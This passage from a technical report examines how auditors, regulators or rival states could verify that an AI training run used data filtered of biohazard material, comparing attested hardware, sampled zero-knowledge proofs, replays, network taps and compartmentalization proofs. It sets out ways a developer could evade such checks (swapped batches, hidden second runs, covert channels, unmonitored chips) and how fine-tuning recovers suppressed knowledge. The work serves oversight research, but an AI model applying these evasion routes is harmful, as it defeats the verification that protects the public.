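*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested filtered biological models with fine-tuning and probing, which reads information directly from a model's internal activity. It concluded that attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities from these models.

*DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as its test subject, reports the smallest amount of retraining data. A filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after training on 100,000 tokens of them, or ten papers at 10,000 tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, and the way each study measured recovery may explain much of the difference. A model can lower its loss by quickly learning how medical papers are written, but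 it needs particular facts to answer questions.

All of these amounts are what an attacker adds after training. An auditor also needs to know how much material the filter can miss during pretraining before the model learns the subject. The 490 papers that a 98% recall would miss contain about 4.9 million tokens, or 0.001% of the hypothetical corpus. That is 49 times the amount in the *DETER* result, but it would be spread across the whole run instead of coming all at the end. The filtered models in the table trained on whatever their filters missed and still scored at chance on the cloze test, so the missed material was too small to matter for that test at that size.

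None of these studies trained a series of language models with different numbers of missed documents to find the threshold. Rathi and Radford's experiment with flipped labels comes closest, but its largest model had 521 million weights. They also say the trend could reverse, with very large models learning a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter, and they call for experiments on models with more than seven billion weights.

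### Attesting a recall figure

The developer can measure the filter's recall with the same kind of hidden test used for a secret filter and attach the result to the proof that the filter ran. An enclave would sign the number of test documents the filter flagged, along with hashes of the test set and the filter.

If a filter flags 149 hazardous test documents in a row, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its recall on documents of that kind is at least 98%. The auditor should repeat the test for every form the material might take, such as papers, lecture notes, forum posts, translations and paraphrases by a language model. Overall recall can be high even when the filter misses one form entirely. In a test set of 900 papers and 100 translations, a filter that caught every paper and no translations would have a recall of 90%.

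Even measuring recall separately for each form does not give the recall on the raw corpus, because the auditor has to guess which forms the corpus contains. Measuring it directly would mean searching the documents that the filter let through. If 490 hazardous papers remain among 400 million documents, an auditor would have to draw about 800,000 at random to expect to find one, and would need a way to recognise it that does not miss the same kinds of documents as the filter.

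### Attesting a test score

The developer can also prove how the finished model performs on questions about the removed subject. The zero-knowledge system of Liang and colleagues suits this because the developer must commit to the model's weights before seeing the questions. Committing first gives no protection if the questions are already public, as WMDP-Bio's are, so the auditor needs new ones.

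The cloze format fits this system well because it needs only the model's loss on each candidate answer. A test of 1,076 questions with four answers each would take 4,304 proofs. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, so the test would take one GPU about six and a half days and cost roughly $300.

Deciding which results to accept is harder. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A difference of about 0.3 may therefore distinguish a model that has had extra training on a subject from one that has not. But Liang and colleagues say that each new task needs its own calibration data, and they warn that a certificate covers only the stated measure, not the model's safety in general.

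A proven low score is also weak evidence of filtering if the model is small or badly trained, because such a model would score low whatever data it was trained on. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models scored too low on medical exams to show any effect of filtering, because even the unfiltered ones had too little medical knowledge.

In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, filtering clearly reduced the average score for predicting the effects of viral mutations, but most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The score for the family that includes influenza barely changed, so an auditor worried about influenza who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the filter worked.

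The developer may also have lowered the score without filtering anything. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge soon returned, while the filtered models still lacked it. A score from the released model therefore cannot show whether the developer removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

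The auditor can check whether the model never learned the knowledge or only suppresses it by testing the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before any safety training. It can also ask for an attested attack, in which an enclave fine-tunes a copy of the model on the specialist papers, records the copy's score every few hundred steps and then deletes the copy. A model that had only suppressed the knowledge would probably regain it almost immediately. For a model with seven billion weights, the attack would take about ten GPU-hours.

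### Training an unfiltered twin

An unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way on the raw corpus, shows what the test can detect. If both models score at chance, the test is too weak or the models are too small, and the result doesn't show whether the filter works. If the twin scores well above the filtered model, the filter is the most likely cause, because little else differs. With the two-term filter, both models would train on practically the same text and score about the same.

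A full-size twin would cost the hypothetical developer another $100 million, but a small pair of models, one trained on the raw corpus and one on the filtered corpus, would cost about $62,000 before any overhead for attestation. This estimate is based on the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, each of which took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $31,000 at $2 per hour, and read 550 billion tokens. The hypothetical corpus is smaller than that, so each model could read its whole corpus. An enclave could train both models, run the tests, sign the two scores together with the corpus roots and delete the unfiltered model, which would be a hazard if kept. Training each model twice from different random starts would show how much of the gap between the scores is due to chance. Maiwald and colleagues could afford only one run per model and list this among their limitations.

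A pair of small models measures the filter's effect only on small models. Experiments so far suggest that the effect grows with model size, so the pair would underestimate it for the full model. But if very large models learn from a few stray documents, the pair would overestimate it. The developer could train pairs at several sizes and attest the trend, although even the largest pair would be far smaller than the released model.

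## The cost of an attested run, and who could check it

Using a pair of small models to test whether a filter works costs about $62,000. Showing that the full-size run used the filtered corpus costs millions, and the amount depends on what the verifier is willing to trust.

### Three budgets

The hypothetical developer could give an auditor access to its data and weights. The auditor would re-run the filter on 7.3 million random documents, apply the memorization test at every checkpoint and replay 20 of the run's 1,000 segments. If the developer won't share its data, it could either filter and train inside attested hardware, or record the whole run and prove 500 randomly chosen steps in zero knowledge. The table shows how much each design would add to the cost of the $100 million run and the $830,000 filter.

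| Extra cost | Samples and replays | Attested hardware | Sampled zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower training | None | $10M to $13M (measured on eight GPUs) | $1.6M to $8.2M (measured on eight GPUs) |
| Hashing during the run | Negligible | Negligible | $0.5M to $1.5M (target) |
| Checking the filter | $15,000 (extrapolated) | Up to $332,000 (extrapolated) | $3,800 (extrapolated) |
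| Checking the run | $3.3M (extrapolated) | Negligible | $7M (extrapolated) |
| Storage for a year | $0.5M to $1.5M (extrapolated) | None extra | $50,000 (estimated) |
| Staff | $0.6M (assumed) | $0.6M (assumed) | $0.6M (assumed) |
| Total | $4.4M to $5.4M | $10.6M to $13.9M | $9.8M to $17.4M |

Even the measured figures come from far smaller models, with about 40 billion weights for protected hardware and seven billion for deterministic training. Choi and colleagues tried their memorization test on models with at most one billion weights.

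The $7 million estimate for proofs depends on the assumed proving speed and equation counts. If each multiplication and addition took 150 equations, the top of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' range, the proofs would cost nearly $12 million. Using their cheaper mixed set of challenges, at $326,000, would cut the total to between $3.1 million and $10.7 million. But they expect claims about data filters to need closer to 500 challenges when the developer adapts to the audit.

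Storage matters most for replays. For a model with 405 billion weights, 1,000 checkpoints take up 810 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price 81 terabytes at about $50,000 a year, so storing the checkpoints would cost about $500,000 a year. Replays also need the optimizer's two running averages, which could triple the cost.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' budget does not include staff, so the staff figure assumes three people paid $200,000 each for a year. Three people would have time to review the training code and spend 770 hours reading sampled documents. The totals leave out equipment that someone would have to build first, such as a secure cluster for the replays or the network devices that the proofs rely on.

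If the run takes 100 days, protected hardware adds 10 to 13 days and deterministic training adds two to eight. Replays don't slow the run, but 20 of them would occupy a cluster of the same size for two days. Proving 500 steps would take 1,024 GPUs about 146 days, longer than the run, although 16,384 GPUs could finish in nine. Each of the auditor's challenge windows could last at most 2.4 hours, the time taken by the last 100 steps, and the developer would have to set the chosen weights aside while it proves them.

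A more expensive check is not always more likely to detect cheating. If the developer replaced 49 batches with the specialist papers and falsified its records to match, the 500 proofs would have a 22% chance of including one of those batches. Attested hardware would cover all of them, provided nobody had broken the chip. The memorization test would probably expose the swap if all 49 batches fell within one segment, because the model would not have been trained on about half of that segment's declared documents. It would probably miss the swap if the papers were spread thinly over the whole run.

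Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and warns that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. As a share of the run's cost, only samples and replays reliably stay under 10%, and none of the three designs comes close to 1%.

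### A second run elsewhere

Each budget covers one declared run. The developer could complete that run honestly and still train another model on the unfiltered corpus in a different data centre. Evidence about the first run may satisfy a customer of the filtered model, but not a state that has signed a treaty banning training on such data. Shavit similarly notes that companies couldn't prove they hadn't trained undisclosed models by publishing hashed records of their runs.

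Shavit proposes keeping track of data-centre chips. Firmware on each chip would save the slice of model weights in its memory at random moments and keep a hash of it. The owner would have to produce a training record that explains each hash, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

Shavit calculates how many inspections it would take to find a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. With ten million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 in 2021.

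Smaller runs need more inspections, and Shavit excludes small-scale training and fine-tuning from the scheme. That would exempt training a copy of the attested model further on the specialist papers, which would cost $49,000 using 128 GPUs rented for eight days at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Network taps and a sealed room

Cankaya's design records what enters and leaves a data centre's AI servers. It is meant for rival states that each assume the other has the best hackers in the world.

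1. A network tap, a device that copies traffic from a cable, hashes everything that passes between the servers and the outside. Nobody can reprogram it, and it doesn't interpret what it hashes.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer the same signal, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap leaks nothing else.
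3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer brings the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre.
5. The room contains three small clusters from different suppliers. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster repeats the computation, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree.

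A developer that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the clusters disagree, or their result differs from the recorded one, the two sides investigate, because a hardware fault could be the cause. The verifier needs relatively few checks. After 3,000 checks without a problem, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false.

To check a filter, a verifier could use the taps to see what text entered the cluster. Any virology papers brought in would have to pass through a tap, and the developer would have to hand them over if the verifier picked their hashes.

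The developer could also try to bypass the taps with hidden signals, such as radio waves or fluctuations on power lines. Cankaya considers it much more practical to hold these channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model's 405 billion weights would take about 200 years. But the specialist papers fill only about half a gigabyte, so smuggling them in would take about 45 days, less than half of a 100-day run. The verifier would then have to detect the papers by repeating the training steps that used them.

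Cankaya's system suits a service that answers prompts better than training. Servers in a training run constantly exchange gradients, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sit on much faster internal links. A related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), covers only traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would make the results of a hidden run harder to get out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the run.

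### Proving that a data centre did no frontier training

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes a different approach to hidden runs. It defines a property called compartmentalization and argues that inference (running a finished model) naturally has it, while frontier training cannot have it.

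Answering prompts and training differ in how much each job depends on earlier ones. Answering a prompt takes only a fixed model and the prompt, so a million prompts are a million small jobs that someone could check separately, but a training step needs the weights and optimizer state that all the previous steps produced. A million-token prompt is about two megabytes, while the weights and optimizer state of a model with 405 billion weights are at least 2.4 terabytes, more than a million times as much.

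The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade it. The developer would not have to reveal confidential information or stop serving customers. A treaty could combine this test with attested filtering, so that the operator of every monitored data centre must either show an attested run on filtered data or prove that no frontier training took place there.

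Reinforcement learning could weaken that arrangement. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is generating and scoring answers, which is inference. A developer could do this on the 95% of its chips that a verifier monitors and use the other 5% in secret. The essay discusses limits on communication between servers, but proofs of compartmentalization might have the same weakness. These proofs are also meant to rule out frontier training, and an eight-day run on 128 GPUs is below that scale.

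Neither taps nor these proofs help with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest using satellite images and intelligence work to learn the broad outline of what another state is building. They also assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, some of which, such as whistleblowers and search warrants, could also expose a hidden run.

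### How soon any of this could be ready

Shavit judged in 2023 that full cryptographic proofs were not viable for checking large training runs, and Baker and colleagues' estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead supports that view. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who do not have full proofs in mind, think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months of their June 2026 paper. The remaining disagreement is whether checking a sample of training steps is enough, which depends on how much a developer could gain from a few hidden steps.

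The 36-month timeline also depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems, including proving backpropagation, and covers only dense models. Liu and Sharma describe the blueprint as a formal sketch. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that developers can fold the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a whole run. Folding gives the auditor less to check, but the developer still has to prove each step.

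Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install across whole clusters. That timeline matters to states that would not trust an existing chipmaker, but a customer or regulator that trusts Nvidia can already use protected GPUs.

Hardware advocates want to remove the need to trust one company. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes open-source chips that anyone could audit, that would resist tampering even by states, and that would enforce rules agreed on by several governments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Petrie and Aarne's 2025 work on this idea, which proposes adding verification chiplets to network cards and could spare developers from replacing their GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that open hardware would reduce reliance on a few vendors, but expect it to take even longer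 because countries would have to agree on the design.

Cankaya is more sceptical of the whole approach. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The MIRI design therefore uses several devices that check one another, and Cankaya requires that inspectors be able to install them within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built one of the necessary parts, a device with fixed circuits that strips hidden signals from network traffic.

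Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that governments would pay for verification hardware in data centres and for a separate data centre that both sides have inspected.

### Who could act as verifier

A paid auditor could start soonest. It could sign a confidentiality agreement, look at the corpus and the weights, and use the cheapest design, which relies on samples and replays. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may not want to fail a client.

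A regulator has more leverage, because it can require developers to keep records and punish those that cheat. The penalties reduce how much checking it needs to do. If exposure cost a developer $400 million in fines and lost work, a 20% chance of detection would deter it from cheating if it valued the unfiltered model at $100 million. The 500 proofs give a 22% chance of detection. A regulator could accept replays, or attested hardware if it trusts the chipmaker and can inspect the machines without warning.

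A rival state probably could not use either design. The developer's government would not let it see the corpus or the weights, and it would have little reason to trust chips from the other side's companies. The rival state could accept sampled proofs once they exist, or Cankaya's sealed room. Shavit suggests that a verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, since the developer must commit to its records before it knows how the verifier will check them.

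Two states would also need a way to handle false alarms, because a cheating state could blame a mismatch on a silent hardware error. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or intent.

Anyone who trusts the chip that signed a statement can compare the hash in it with that of an open-weight model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to compress their sampled proofs into a file of about 200 kilobytes, small enough for anyone to download and check. Readers would still have to trust that the auditor chose the steps at random after the record was final, although using a public lottery draw to choose them could remove that need. The public could use replays only if the developer published its corpus, training records and checkpoints, and someone would still have to pay $100,000 for each segment.
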